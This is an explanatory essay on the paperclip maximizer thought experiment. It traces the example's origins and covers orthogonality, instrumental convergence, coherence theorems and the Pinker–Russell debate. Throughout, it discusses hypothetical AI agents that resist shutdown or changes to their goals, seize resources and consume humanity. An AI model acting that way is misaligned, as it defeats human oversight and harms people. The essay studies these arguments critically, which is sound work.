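# Does refuting the paperclip maximizer refute the case for AI risk?

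## Where the paperclip maximizer came from and what it was meant to show

The paperclip maximizer is an imagined superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It kills all humans because it turns everything it can reach, including people and their planet, into paperclips or machinery for making them. Writers who think advanced AI could do catastrophic harm have used the example since 2003. Its critics include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientists Melanie Mitchell and Yann LeCun, and the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang. Some critics hold that such a machine makes no sense, because nothing that intelligent could have such a stupid goal. Others hold that nobody would build it, or that it describes corporations better than computers. Critics have taken these faults to weaken the wider case for AI risk. Loosemore's *The Maverick Nanny with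 a Dopamine Drip* calls a whole class of such scenarios "logically incoherent", including those in which programmers had set out to make the AI friendly.

Defenders of the case for AI risk usually reply that the paperclips are only an illustration. Whether that reply works depends on what the example illustrates, and the two people with a claim to have invented it have given different answers.

### Bostrom's paper and Bostrom's book

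The paperclip maximizer first appeared in print in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, does not qualify because it was good at only one thing. Corporations do not qualify either, because they are too loosely integrated to be a single intellect and do much worse than one person at many tasks.

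Paperclips come up twice in the paper. Bostrom first mentions them while warning against picturing a superintelligence as a kind of person. Humans are rarely willing slaves, he writes, but a machine could have serving humanity as its highest goal and feel no urge to rebel. It could equally have a goal that is "completely arbitrary", such as making paperclips, and resist any attempt to change it. Bostrom claims only that this is possible and gives no probability. He mentions paperclips again when listing ways that creating a superintelligence could go wrong. A "well-meaning team of programmers" might "make a big mistake in designing its goal system", which could produce a machine that converts the earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip plants. He adds a subtler failure in which the machine brings about a world that looks desirable now but lacks something essential to human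 flourishing.

Between the two passages, Bostrom argues that the machine would not change its goal. Suppose an agent's top goal is X, and it could rewrite itself to want Y instead. It would judge the rewrite by the goal it has at the time, which is X. An agent that wants Y will probably do less for X, so the agent declines the rewrite. Bostrom restricts the argument to a machine with "a definite, declarative goal-structure with a clearly identified top goal". He exempts human beings, whose evolved drives and ideals compete with one another and who may have no top goal at all. He also thinks the argument is a reason to build machines with this structure, because a friendly goal would be as stable as a paperclip goal. The paper is much more hopeful than its reputation, and ends by suggesting that the way to minimize overall risk is to build superintelligence as soon as possible, though with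 great care.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the example to a far larger public and set it in a factory. An AI that runs the production line has the final goal of maximizing paperclip output, and it proceeds to consume the earth and then the reachable universe. Bostrom uses the case to illustrate what he calls infrastructure profusion, in which an agent with a harmless-looking goal covers everything with equipment for pursuing it. He then tries the obvious repair, asking for exactly one million paperclips. But a machine that reasons in probabilities never becomes perfectly certain that it has made a million. If it has no other goal, another sensor or recount is always of some use, so it keeps acquiring resources. Bostrom's example is meant to show that a goal need not be grand or hostile to be dangerous, and that capping the goal may not help.

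### The two theses behind the example

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. The paperclip maximizer's final goal is paperclips, and it wants steel, money and electricity only as means to make them. The argument for AI risk depends mostly on two general claims about final goals, and the paperclip maximizer has become the standard example for explaining both.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A paperclip maximizer could understand human morality perfectly well and still have no reason, given its own goal, to act on it. In a 2014 article that Hot Air excerpted as *You should be terrified of superintelligent machines*, Bostrom supports the thesis by comparing an AI with an intelligent alien. The alien would presumably have evolved, so it would not be surprising if it cared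 about food, injury, temperature or offspring, and perhaps about its reputation if it belonged to a social species. An AI has no such history and need not care about any of these things for their own sake.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the organisation now known as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put the thesis somewhat differently in a challenge to the economist Bryan Caplan. As Caplan (2016) quotes him, intelligence can serve "any compact goal", AIs are not automatically nice, and moral internalism is false. (Moral internalism is the view that sincerely judging an act to be right always brings at least some motivation to do it.) Caplan accepted that AIs are not automatically nice, but complained that the jargon left him unable to tell whether he agreed with the rest. The point he accepted matters most for safety, but it is modest. The thesis concerns which minds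 could exist, so a forecast would also need an estimate of which minds a laboratory is likely to produce.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals give reason to pursue the same means. A paperclip maximizer can make more paperclips if it controls more matter, and there will be fewer if someone switches it off or changes its goal. Greater intelligence would also help, so it has a reason to improve itself even though it does not value intelligence for its own sake. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, suggested that a machine told to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, might seize the earth's resources to build computers. Its goal has nothing to do with paperclips, but its plan is much the same. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the reason to stay switched on with a robot that cannot fetch the coffee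 if it is dead. In Yudkowsky's version for Caplan, the maximizer does not hate people, but they are made of atoms that it can use for something else.

Together the theses are meant to show that a very intelligent machine would not necessarily work out what is worth wanting, and that a machine with no ill will would not necessarily leave people alone. The choice of paperclips helps make the second point. The Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an encyclopedia entry on a discussion site for AI safety researchers, says paperclips suit the purpose because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because they carry little emotional charge, unlike a cure for cancer or victory in war. On this account, the implausibility that critics object to was deliberate. The entry also responds to the complaint that the machine is stupid. It concedes that the same behaviour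 would be stupid in a human, who would be sacrificing life, love and variety, but says the machine does not value those things.

### Who thought of it first

The earliest dated text is a message Yudkowsky sent on 11 March 2003 to the Extropians list, a mailing list for enthusiasts of radical technological change. He wrote that the kind of hostile AI he worried about would disturb him less if it had any of the qualities under discussion apart from "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden from 28 July to 2 August that year, and the text appeared on his website within days.

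That public lead of nearly five months doesn't settle who thought of the example first. Authors submit conference papers well ahead of the event, so Bostrom may have written his passage before March. He cites Yudkowsky twice in the paper on other matters but credits nobody for the paperclips. The two men knew each other's work, and one could have picked up the example from the other in conversation. In a podcast interview that MIRI transcribed as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), Yudkowsky said that the idea was his as far as he knew, but added, "It could still be Bostrom."

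Yudkowsky also believes he wrote an earlier, fuller message, and in February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it. No such message has been found. A search of the Extropians archive and of SL4, a list Yudkowsky founded, found no mention of paperclips before March 2003. But the search dated the first discussion on SL4 to June 2004, missing a message Yudkowsky sent there that February, so its failure to find an earlier message is only weak evidence that none exists. In the Alignment Forum entry, editors first credited Bostrom, then conversations between the two men, and finally Yudkowsky's post on the Extropians list. The record supports Yudkowsky as the first to use the example in public, but it cannot show who thought of it first, and more than one person may have come up with it independently.

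### An order carried out, or a goal nobody gave

The disagreement over what the example means matters more to the case for AI risk than the disagreement over who gets credit for it. On the familiar reading, somebody tells an AI to make paperclips, typically in a factory, and the AI does so without limit. Researchers call this outer misalignment, meaning that the designers specified the wrong goal. On the other reading, nobody asks for paperclips. The designers specify a sensible goal, but training leaves the system with a different one, which is called inner misalignment.

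Yudkowsky says that he meant the second. He told Harris that somebody had argued that people should not stand in the way of minds smarter than themselves, since whatever such minds created would be worthwhile. He answered that he feared "a randomly rolled utility function". A utility function scores every outcome by how much an agent prefers it, and the highest-scoring outcome of a random one might be a universe full of tiny molecular shapes that look like paperclips. He regards the factory story as a distortion introduced by retelling. He argues that the first general AI will come out of a research laboratory, where people "are not dumb enough to tell their AI to make paperclips". He worries instead about the technical problem of getting any chosen goal into a machine and keeping it there. Paperclips stand for whatever the machine ends up pursuing in place of that goal, something "worthless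 even from a very cosmopolitan perspective".

The early texts do not support this very well. The March 2003 message describes a machine that manufactures paperclips, but the sentence about them contains nothing on molecular shapes or how the machine got its goal. In the February 2004 SL4 message, *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, Yudkowsky (2004) was arguing about whether distant copies of one mind would diverge. His correspondent, the engineer Keith Henson, suggested that a paperclip machine might reflect on what paperclips are for and switch to report covers or magnetic media. Yudkowsky asked why that would matter to a mind that wants only paperclips, and remarked that anyone who wants something else "should not build a paperclip optimization process". His point was that such a mind would keep its goal. If the remark about building one favours either reading, it favours the one in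 which the builder picks the goal.

Bostrom's wording in 2003 also seems to support that reading, since a mistake in designing a goal system is a mistake of specification. But he doesn't say there that the programmers wanted paperclips, and the factory manager who gives an order comes from the 2014 book. Yudkowsky's account of his original intention therefore rests mainly on his own recollection some fifteen years later. He may well be right, and the fuller message he remembers might confirm his account if anyone found it. The editors of the Alignment Forum entry seem to have reached a similar view. An earlier version stated as fact that the intended lesson was inner misalignment, while the current one reports that Yudkowsky has since said so.

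The same editors renamed the entry "squiggle maximizer", meaning an AI that fills the universe with some small pattern of no value to anyone, a goal nobody gave it. The new name avoids implying that someone asked for the product. In 2024 Yudkowsky allowed that the products might just as well be large and intricate, such as giant mechanical clocks. The history of the word does not make either warning sounder than the other, and they are open to different objections. "Nobody would give that instruction" is a fair reply to the factory story but does not apply to the squiggle version. Unlike the factory story, however, the squiggle version needs an argument that training would instil goals nobody chose and that those goals would be about as worthless as paperclips.

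### How the example spread

The versions that spread were the factory one and a vaguer one in which the machine simply has an odd goal. The posts that GreaterWrong lists under *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* give a rough chronology. In July 2011 a forum member noted that the novelist who wrote *Robopocalypse*, about a robot uprising, had cited Yudkowsky's scenario. Around 2012 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson used paperclips on his blog to explain what Yudkowsky meant by "friendly" AI, though he doubted that there was a single key to AI. The *Guardian* covered the scenario in 2014 and the *Economist* in 2016.

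The browser game *Universal Paperclips*, released in October 2017, probably did more than any article to spread the idea. The player is the AI, which starts by making one paperclip per click and finishes when the universe has run out of matter. Many players find that they want the number of paperclips to go up. The *New Yorker* ran an essay on the game's philosophical depths in 2019. By 2021 the phrase was also being applied to existing institutions, as in a forum post that credited the finance columnist Matt Levine with spotting a real paperclip maximizer in Reddit. Know Your Meme's *Paperclip Maximizer* now explains the phrase and credits Bostrom.

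Reference works entrenched the factory reading. In February 2022, Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* described an AI "tasked with manufacturing paperclips" and drew the moral that even harmless-seeming goals are dangerous when someone programs them in. TDWI's *The Thought Experiment Behind AI Alignment* (2026), written for people who work with data, still begins with an AI given one goal, and says that few other ideas have influenced AI safety research as much. It dates the whole scenario to Bostrom in 2003, including the machine's resistance to shutdown and its use of human atoms. Neither detail is in the 2003 paper, where the machine resists changes to its goal and converts the planet. Retellings have added later arguments about instrumental convergence to the original story, and many readers now take the story to be the argument itself.

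## Coherent preferences and simple goals are different things

The argument behind the story can do without paperclips. A common version of it starts from the idea that a very capable AI would have consistent preferences, and it has five premises:

1. Advanced AI will act as a goal-directed agent, choosing its actions for what they will bring about.
2. Pressure against wasteful choices will make the agent's preferences coherent, meaning consistent enough for someone to describe the agent as maximizing the expected value of one utility function.
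3. The resulting goal need not include the things humans value.
4. Most such goals give the agent reason to gain resources and to resist interference.
5. A capable enough system would succeed.

If all five premises are true, humans could lose everything to a machine that has no use for them. The premise about human values applies the orthogonality thesis, and the premise about resources is instrumental convergence. Each premise is a matter of probability. Someone who gives each an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should put the chance that all five are true at about one in three, so an objection that makes even one premise much less likely matters.

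No premise in the case for AI risk requires an AI's goal to be single or simple. A goal is simple if it has a short description, such as "more paperclips". An agent is coherent if its preferences are consistent with each other, however long the list of them is. The paperclip maximizer has a simple goal and is also coherent, so an objection to its simplicity can easily be mistaken for an objection to its coherence.

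*The Basic AI Drives*, by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), did much to bring the coherence premise into AI safety. Omohundro assumed that intelligent systems will find ways to improve themselves, and argued that in doing so they would clarify their goals, represent them as utility functions and try to act like the rational agents of economics. He thought almost all of them would then protect their utility functions from modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources, though he discussed some that would want to change their utility functions.

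### The axioms and the money pump

The mathematics comes from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. (A sure thing is a lottery with one outcome.) The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy four axioms if and only if someone could give every outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. To get the expected utility of a lottery, one multiplies each outcome's number by its probability and adds up the results. In plain words, the axioms are:

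- Completeness: faced with any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them. It never finds them impossible to compare.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a coin flip between X and Z to the same coin flip between Y and Z.
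- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and some other gamble between them is worse. No outcome is infinitely better or worse than another.

Nothing in the theorem concerns waste or loss, so to predict how an AI will behave, writers add a money pump to the axioms. This is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off with certainty. Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) begins with a customer who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion. He is about to receive a slice of mushroom and pays a penny to get pineapple instead. He then swaps pineapple for onion and onion for mushroom, both for free, and ends up with the slice he started with and one penny less. No set of numbers could represent his tastes, because the score for onion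 would have to be higher than itself. In Omohundro's version, a traveller with circular preferences between Berkeley, San Francisco and San Jose wastes a lot of time in taxis.

Breaking the independence axiom can also cost money, though less obviously. Yudkowsky adapts a choice problem called the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. With the utility of winning nothing set at zero, the first preference requires the utility of $1 million to be more than 0.9 times that of $5 million, and the second requires it to be less, so no utility function can represent both preferences.

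To turn this into a money pump, suppose a coin flip decides whether the person gets nothing or the prize selected by a switch. Position A gives $1 million for certain, and position B gives a 90 per cent chance of $5 million. Before the flip, the choice is between a 50 per cent chance of $1 million and a 45 per cent chance of $5 million, and the person pays a penny to move the switch from A to B. If the person wins the flip, the choice is between a certain $1 million and a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, and the person pays a second penny to move the switch back to A.

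Yudkowsky argues that a mind much more capable than a human's would look coherent to people. If humans could easily spot a way in which it was wasting what it wanted, so could the machine or whatever process had optimized it, and one of them would probably have removed the waste already. Any remaining incoherence would be too subtle for people to predict or exploit. He doesn't claim that any mind could be perfectly coherent, since working out every consequence of one's preferences usually takes too much computation.

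### One scale, many goods

An agent with one utility function can value any number of goods, as long as it measures them all on a single scale. Yudkowsky's main illustration is a hospital administrator called Robert, who comes from a psychology experiment published in 2000. Robert could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old or on other hospital needs, and most subjects were angry with him for considering the question. Yudkowsky gives him more options, including a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three lives. If Robert pays for the liver and turns down the machine, he saves one life when he could have saved three and had $900,000 left. If no rearrangement of his budget would save more lives, his choices fit some consistent price per life, at least where each option is small compared with the budget. This holds even though Robert is assumed not to care about money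 at all and may never have thought of a price.

Robert might also value some lives more than others. He could count one ten-year-old as equal to five seventy-year-olds, or to two, and Yudkowsky's reasoning allows either. It only rules out switching between ratios in ways that leave fewer people alive in one age group and no more in any other. The same problem can arise with fruit. Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades all eight apples for two oranges, then sells one orange for two apples and another for three. She ends up with five apples and one orange, three apples fewer than she started with and no more oranges. Her mistake was to buy oranges at four apples each and sell them for less, which she could avoid while still valuing both fruits.

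Coherence simplifies an agent's preferences in one limited sense. With a thousand possible outcomes there are 499,500 pairs to choose between, and a coherent agent's choices among them all follow from a list of a thousand numbers, one for each outcome. But those numbers need not follow any pattern that would make the list shorter. Some writers expect an AI that reflects on its goals to compress them into something simpler, though the coherence axioms do not imply that it will.

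An agent can therefore have either property without the other:

| | Coherent preferences | Incoherent preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Simple goal | The paperclip maximizer, for which more paperclips are always better | An agent that wants only paperclips, but prefers steel ones to brass, brass to plastic and plastic to steel |
| Plural values | An agent with utility log a + log b + log c, where a, b and c are amounts of three different goods | Alice, who wants apples and oranges but buys and sells oranges at inconsistent prices |

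An agent can care only about paperclips and still have circular preferences. Suppose it has a plastic paperclip and will pay a cent for any improvement. It pays a cent to swap plastic for brass, another to swap brass for steel, and a third to swap steel for plastic. It now has the same paperclip as before and is three cents poorer. After a thousand rounds it has lost $30 that it could have spent on wire to make more paperclips.

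The agent with three goods has plural values and never loses money this way. Let the goods be music, forests and mathematical proofs, with some positive amount of each. (The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, which the continuity axiom does not allow as a utility.) The agent wants all three for their own sake and trades them off against one another, caring most about whichever is scarcest. Suppose it has resources R, and one unit of resources produces one unit of any good. Its best plan is to divide R equally, because whenever it has more music than forest, moving a little from music to forest adds more utility than it removes. Its utility is then 3 log(R/3). Doubling its resources raises this to 3 log(2R/3), a gain of 3 log 2, or about 2.08 with natural logarithms, whatever the value of R. Going from a million planets to two million is therefore worth as much to this agent as going from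 one to two. It always has a use for more resources, and it gets none of the extra if someone switches it off.

The agent with three goods is more careful than the paperclip maximizer in one respect. An agent whose utility is the number of paperclips would stake everything it has on a 50 per cent chance of tripling its resources. The agent with three goods wouldn't, since it is indifferent to a coin flip between doubling and halving its resources. But this caution comes from the logarithms in its utility function, not from the number of goods. An agent that wanted only paperclips, with utility log a, would accept and refuse the same gambles over resources, while an agent with three goods and utility a + b + c would gamble as freely as the paperclip maximizer.

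Having several values could help humans in a different way, because a longer list is more likely to include something they care about. If one of the three goods were human flourishing, this agent would devote a third of its resources to it. If none of them were, people would be as much of an obstacle to this agent as to the paperclip maximizer. The premise about human values is therefore about what the agent values, and the number of its values doesn't settle whether the premise is true.

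Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, extends the point about resources to most goals. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe the earlier versions of this argument by Omohundro and Bostrom as intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical", and give a mathematical version. Their result assumes that extra resources let the agent follow a strategy with strictly higher utility. This holds for the agent with three goods, but not for an agent that can already achieve its maximum utility with the resources it has. One objection to the coherence premise starts from agents of that kind.

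### Any behaviour maximizes something

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argues in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that coherence alone rules out no behavior. For a robot that lies on the floor and twitches, we can define a utility function that gives 1 to the action the robot would in fact take after each complete history of its observations and actions, and 0 to every other action. The robot scores 1 at every step and any other policy would score less, so the robot is a perfect utility maximizer. Yet it has no interest in resources and does not care whether anyone switches it off.

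The same defense works for the agent that pays to cycle through plastic, brass and steel paperclips, because it may value the trading itself. People often defend their own choices this way, and they are often right. Someone who buys a ticket to Paris and then a ticket home has paid twice to end up where they started, but the airline has not exploited them if they wanted a few days in Paris. The axioms restrict how preferences fit together, not what they are about, so an agent can have preferences over whole histories of the world, including every twitch.

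Shah argues only against the claim that we can infer that a system is goal-directed from its intelligence alone, not against the separate claim that humans are particularly likely to build goal-directed systems. His objection therefore defeats the inference some readers had drawn from the theorems to dangerous AI. It doesn't defeat the five-premise argument, which has goal-directedness as a separate premise, but its defenders must support that premise with something other than coherence.

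*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* grants that Shah's argument is technically sound, but says it overlooks that a system's behaviour will look goal-directed when it is useful to model the system as a utility maximizer. The twitching robot's utility function isn't useful, because you can't write it down until you know everything the robot will do. A chess program's utility function is useful, because "it wants to win" predicts moves that nobody has worked out in advance. I think this is right about the utility-maximizer models people bother to use, but it leaves open whether such models will fit advanced AI.

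A stronger reply is that developers already train language models partly by grading the results of long tasks, and a system that wastes effort gets worse grades. This kind of training favours systems that steer towards outcomes, and it would hardly ever produce one whose ultimate goal was to perform a particular sequence of twitches. This is the right sort of evidence for the goal-directedness premise, but it comes from facts about training and commerce, which could change if developers trained their systems differently.

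### Preferences with gaps

*There are no coherence theorems*, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley (posting as EJT), disputes the link between the axioms and the money pumps. Writers on AI safety had often claimed that certain theorems show an agent will be open to dominated strategies unless it maximizes expected utility. (A dominated strategy leaves the agent worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none.) Thornley went through the theorems they cited and found that none of them shows this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which concern sets of bets that guarantee a loss, constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. Yudkowsky had pointed to the complete class theorem as the real argument for expected utility, though he admitted that he couldn't reduce it to a simple demonstration. That theorem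 does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Thornley thinks an advanced agent could do without the axiom of Completeness. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. For many people it wouldn't, and Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with one such gap has no utility function in the von Neumann–Morgenstern sense.

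An agent with gaps can be money-pumped. Suppose it has the egg and a dollar. It has no preference between that and the album, so it might swap them for the album. It also has no preference between the album and the egg alone, so it might then swap the album for the egg, losing a dollar overall. But its preferences don't require it to make both swaps. To prevent the loss, Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option strictly worse than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that has given up the egg and the dollar refuses the egg alone and keeps the album.

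Thornley shows that the policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming and it can reason backwards from them. Such an agent would not enter a series of trades in which every possible result was worse than something it could have now, so the policy always leaves it an acceptable choice. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money pumps for all four axioms in 2022, but those for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, so Thornley's objection may undermine them too.

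A weaker answer is that real agents do not know what trades are coming. An agent might turn down two good options at different times and later have to choose between slightly worse versions of them, both of which the policy forbids. But as long as the agent can keep what it has, it needs only to remember what it turned down. If events force a bad choice on it, Thornley can blame the loss on ignorance, which also hurts agents with complete preferences. A stronger answer is that the policy makes the agent act more and more as if it had filled the gaps in its preferences. Once it has chosen the album over the egg and the dollar, it refuses to trade the album for the egg, as if it preferred the album. An agent with complete preferences gets the same protection without having to remember anything.

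A commenter on the EA Forum copy of *There are no coherence theorems* called the title "straightforwardly wrong" and wanted a more compelling case against completeness. The disagreement is partly about words. Yudkowsky used "coherence theorem" loosely, for any result showing that an agent that avoids some kind of self-defeating behaviour has some kind of consistency, and such results exist. But Thornley seems to be right that no theorem rules out a capable agent with gaps in its preferences. Money pumps are also better suited to showing what a rational agent ought to prefer than to predicting what an artificial agent will prefer.

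His argument weakens the premise about resources less. An agent that can't compare music with forests can still prefer more of both to less of both, and twice the resources would let it have more of both. The gaps in its preferences would make it safer only if they were in the right places, for instance between outcomes in which humans stay in charge and outcomes in which they don't.

### How strong the pressure is

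Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the coherence premise against Shah but doubts how much it can establish. She objects that he treats the matter as one of logical implication rather than probability. Coherence can make the twitching robot less likely without ruling it out. She also denies that behaviour alone settles whether an agent is coherent. Two couples might be sitting in parked cars, one happy to be there and the other unable to agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars are behaving identically, but the second will probably drive off once the argument is over.

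Grace applies this to an imagined assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. An observer could say it wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it wants its owner to have a good membership and more money, and is weighing the two inconsistently, it is wasting money by its own standards. Grace describes three sources of pressure to change: the agent may correct itself, its makers may correct it, or more coherent competitors may beat it.

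She expects such corrections to make an agent less conflicted but otherwise change it little. A creature that will trade anywhere between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on about twelve. It is unlikely to develop a passion for a particular sequence of trades, or for something unrelated, such as riding a dolphin. On her account, the creature still wants balls of both colours, so becoming more coherent doesn't push it towards wanting only one thing. It does become more effective, since an agent that sometimes works for an outcome and sometimes against it wastes effort. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* combines her view with Shah's: coherence is consistent with any behaviour, but more coherent agents are probably more goal-directed.

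Grace does not know how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Humans still fail the Allais test after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution, but she notes that machines have sometimes done quickly what took humans that long, so the comparison proves little. She is also unsure whether an incoherent creature should want to reform by its own standards. The pizza customer lost a penny, but he considered every swap an improvement, and it isn't obvious why the penny should outweigh the improvements. The arguments may not apply at all to a system that has only tendencies to behave in certain ways and nothing like preferences. Researchers have begun to measure how coherent language models' preferences are, which is a better way to find out than arguing from the axioms.

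If the pressure toward coherence is weak, how much that weakens the risk argument depends on where the incoherence remains. An AI that keeps switching between conflicting main aims would struggle to carry out a long plan against human opposition. Milder incoherence is less of an obstacle. People who give inconsistent answers about gambles still save money, build companies and resist being killed.

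## Pinker: a machine that makes only paperclips would be stupid

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, thinks the paperclip story is self-contradictory because a machine brilliant enough to turn the planet into paperclips would not be foolish enough to do it. He made this argument in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), repeated it in a 2019 essay for the anthology *Possible Minds*, and defended it against Stuart Russell in 2020. If he is right, replacing paperclips with a better example would not save the case for AI risk, because any AI clever enough to overpower humans would be too sensible to do so for the sake of one goal.

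### The self-refuting scenario

The 2019 essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, addresses two fears. One is that intelligent machines will want to dominate us. Pinker answers that this confuses intelligence with motivation. He defines intelligence as "the ability to deploy novel means to attain a goal", and says that the goals are "extraneous to the intelligence". Humans like to dominate rivals because natural selection, a competitive process, produced them, and a machine designed by engineers need not have that desire. Bostrom makes much the same point when he compares an AI to an evolved alien.

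The other fear is that a machine will do what we ask and ignore everything else we care about. An AI that controls the water level behind a dam might flood a town. An AI told to make people happy might put everyone on a dopamine drip, or rewire our brains so that we are happiest sitting in jars. Pinker puts the paperclip maximizer in this group and calls all these scenarios "self-refuting". He says they require humans who can design an all-powerful AI but would hand it control of the universe without testing it, and an AI that can transmute elements and rewire brains but causes havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding".

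Neither combination is a contradiction as it stands. Clever people do reckless things, and a system can be very good at one task and very bad at another. Pinker himself describes each AI system of 2019 as an "idiot savant". To get a contradiction, he needs the missing ability to be part of intelligence, and he says it is. He writes that the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals is not an extra that engineers might forget to install; "it is intelligence." He says the same of working out what a speaker means in context. His complaint about the designers is a claim about engineering practice, which Yann LeCun has pressed harder. His claim about the machine goes further, because it would hold however careless the designers were.

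The sentence about conflicting goals appears almost unchanged in *Enlightenment Now*. Aaronson quotes it in *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now* and finds it hard to reconcile with the rest of the book's case. Pinker also argues in the book that intelligence is a bundle of special-purpose tools and that an AI could have quite different motives from ours. Aaronson asks why, if the tools are separate from the motives, a great deal of intelligence couldn't serve goals that look insane to us. People have often put great intelligence into ends that others find base or bizarre. Pinker assumes that goals are independent of intelligence when he answers the fear of domination, but his answer to the paperclip maximizer works only if intelligence rules some goals out.

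### Whose goals are in conflict?

Pinker might escape this tension, depending on whose conflicting goals he means. If he means the machine's own, he is probably right that weighing them well is a large part of intelligence. A machine with the goals of holding the water level and protecting the town would be stupid if it flooded the town because it lost track of the second goal. But a machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips has no second final goal to lose track of. It would still have to make trade-offs, such as between wire and electricity, or between paperclips today and a factory that makes more of them next year, and a superintelligent machine would be extremely good at this.

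If Pinker instead means the goals of everyone the machine affects, he is claiming that an intelligent machine would give weight to what those people want. His own view of goals rules this out, because a machine can know that the townspeople want to live without wanting them to live.

On the first reading, the machine Pinker calls intelligent is very close to the coherent agent in the argument for AI risk. If an agent always balances its goals well, it trades them off at consistent rates, and if its preferences also have no gaps, a single utility function describes it. Pinker has therefore given a reason to expect that a very intelligent machine would be coherent, but no reason to expect any particular goal to be among its goals.

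Pinker's own dam example shows that an AI can balance several goals and still cause harm. An AI running the dam might have three goals: to keep the reservoir within a safe range, to sell as much electricity as possible and to limit wear on the gates. If a storm were coming, releasing water early would lose $40,000 of electricity, while releasing it late would flood a village downstream but wouldn't affect any of the three goals. An AI that weighed these goals perfectly would therefore flood the village. Adding a fourth goal would prevent this only if that goal covered harm to people downstream.

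### Russell's answer: many goals are one ranking

Russell made the general version of this point in the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI* (2020). Pinker had argued that even our stupid artifacts have more than one goal. Car designers, for example, don't just make a car get from A to B as fast as possible; they also give it brakes, a steering wheel, a muffler and a catalytic converter. He agreed that a "super-optimizer" with one goal would be a menace, but thought it "self-evidently unintelligent".

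Russell replied that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean behaving as we would wish. On that definition an intelligent machine would not be dangerous, but nobody knows how to build one. He also called the contrast between one goal and many a "red herring". However many goals a machine has, they combine into a ranking of possible futures, and the risk depends on whether that ranking matches ours. Designers could put a thousand terms into the objective and leave out a million more that never occurred to them. For example, lists of human values don't mention the colour of the sky because nobody can change it, but a lot of people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes.

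According to Russell, an optimizer will typically push whatever its designers left out to an extreme, because doing so lets it score better on what they put in. The gain can be small, as the agent that values music, forests and mathematical proofs shows. Suppose that people value those three goods and also clean air, and that the agent has 100 units of resources to divide. Its best plan gives 33.3 units to each of its own goods and none to clean air. Setting aside one unit for clean air would lower its utility only from 10.52 to 10.49, but the agent won't do it because it places no value on clean air. The example assumes that the agent's own goods don't depend on clean air. If forests could not grow without it, the agent would provide some, so an omission is less dangerous when the missing good is needed for one that the machine values.

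Pinker objected that the frightening stories still all feature a single goal. Russell explained that they are meant to refute simple proposals. If someone suggests telling an AI to make people happy, the story of the dopamine drip shows what is wrong with the suggestion. The philosopher G. E. Moore argued in a similar way against defining the good as pleasure, and nobody calls him naive for it. Pinker thought this was an excellent argument against an all-powerful AI whose only goal is to maximize happiness, but doubted that AI researchers needed to hear it. He has a point about the stories, because a story about one goal cannot show that a machine with a thousand goals would do harm. The stories also leave out the argument about omitted values, but Pinker's objection doesn't answer that argument.

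Russell was sceptical about testing too. Intel ran billions of test calculations on its Pentium chip and still missed an arithmetic fault. Testing a machine that acts on the world would be much harder, because the testers would need to simulate how the world responds to everything the machine might try.

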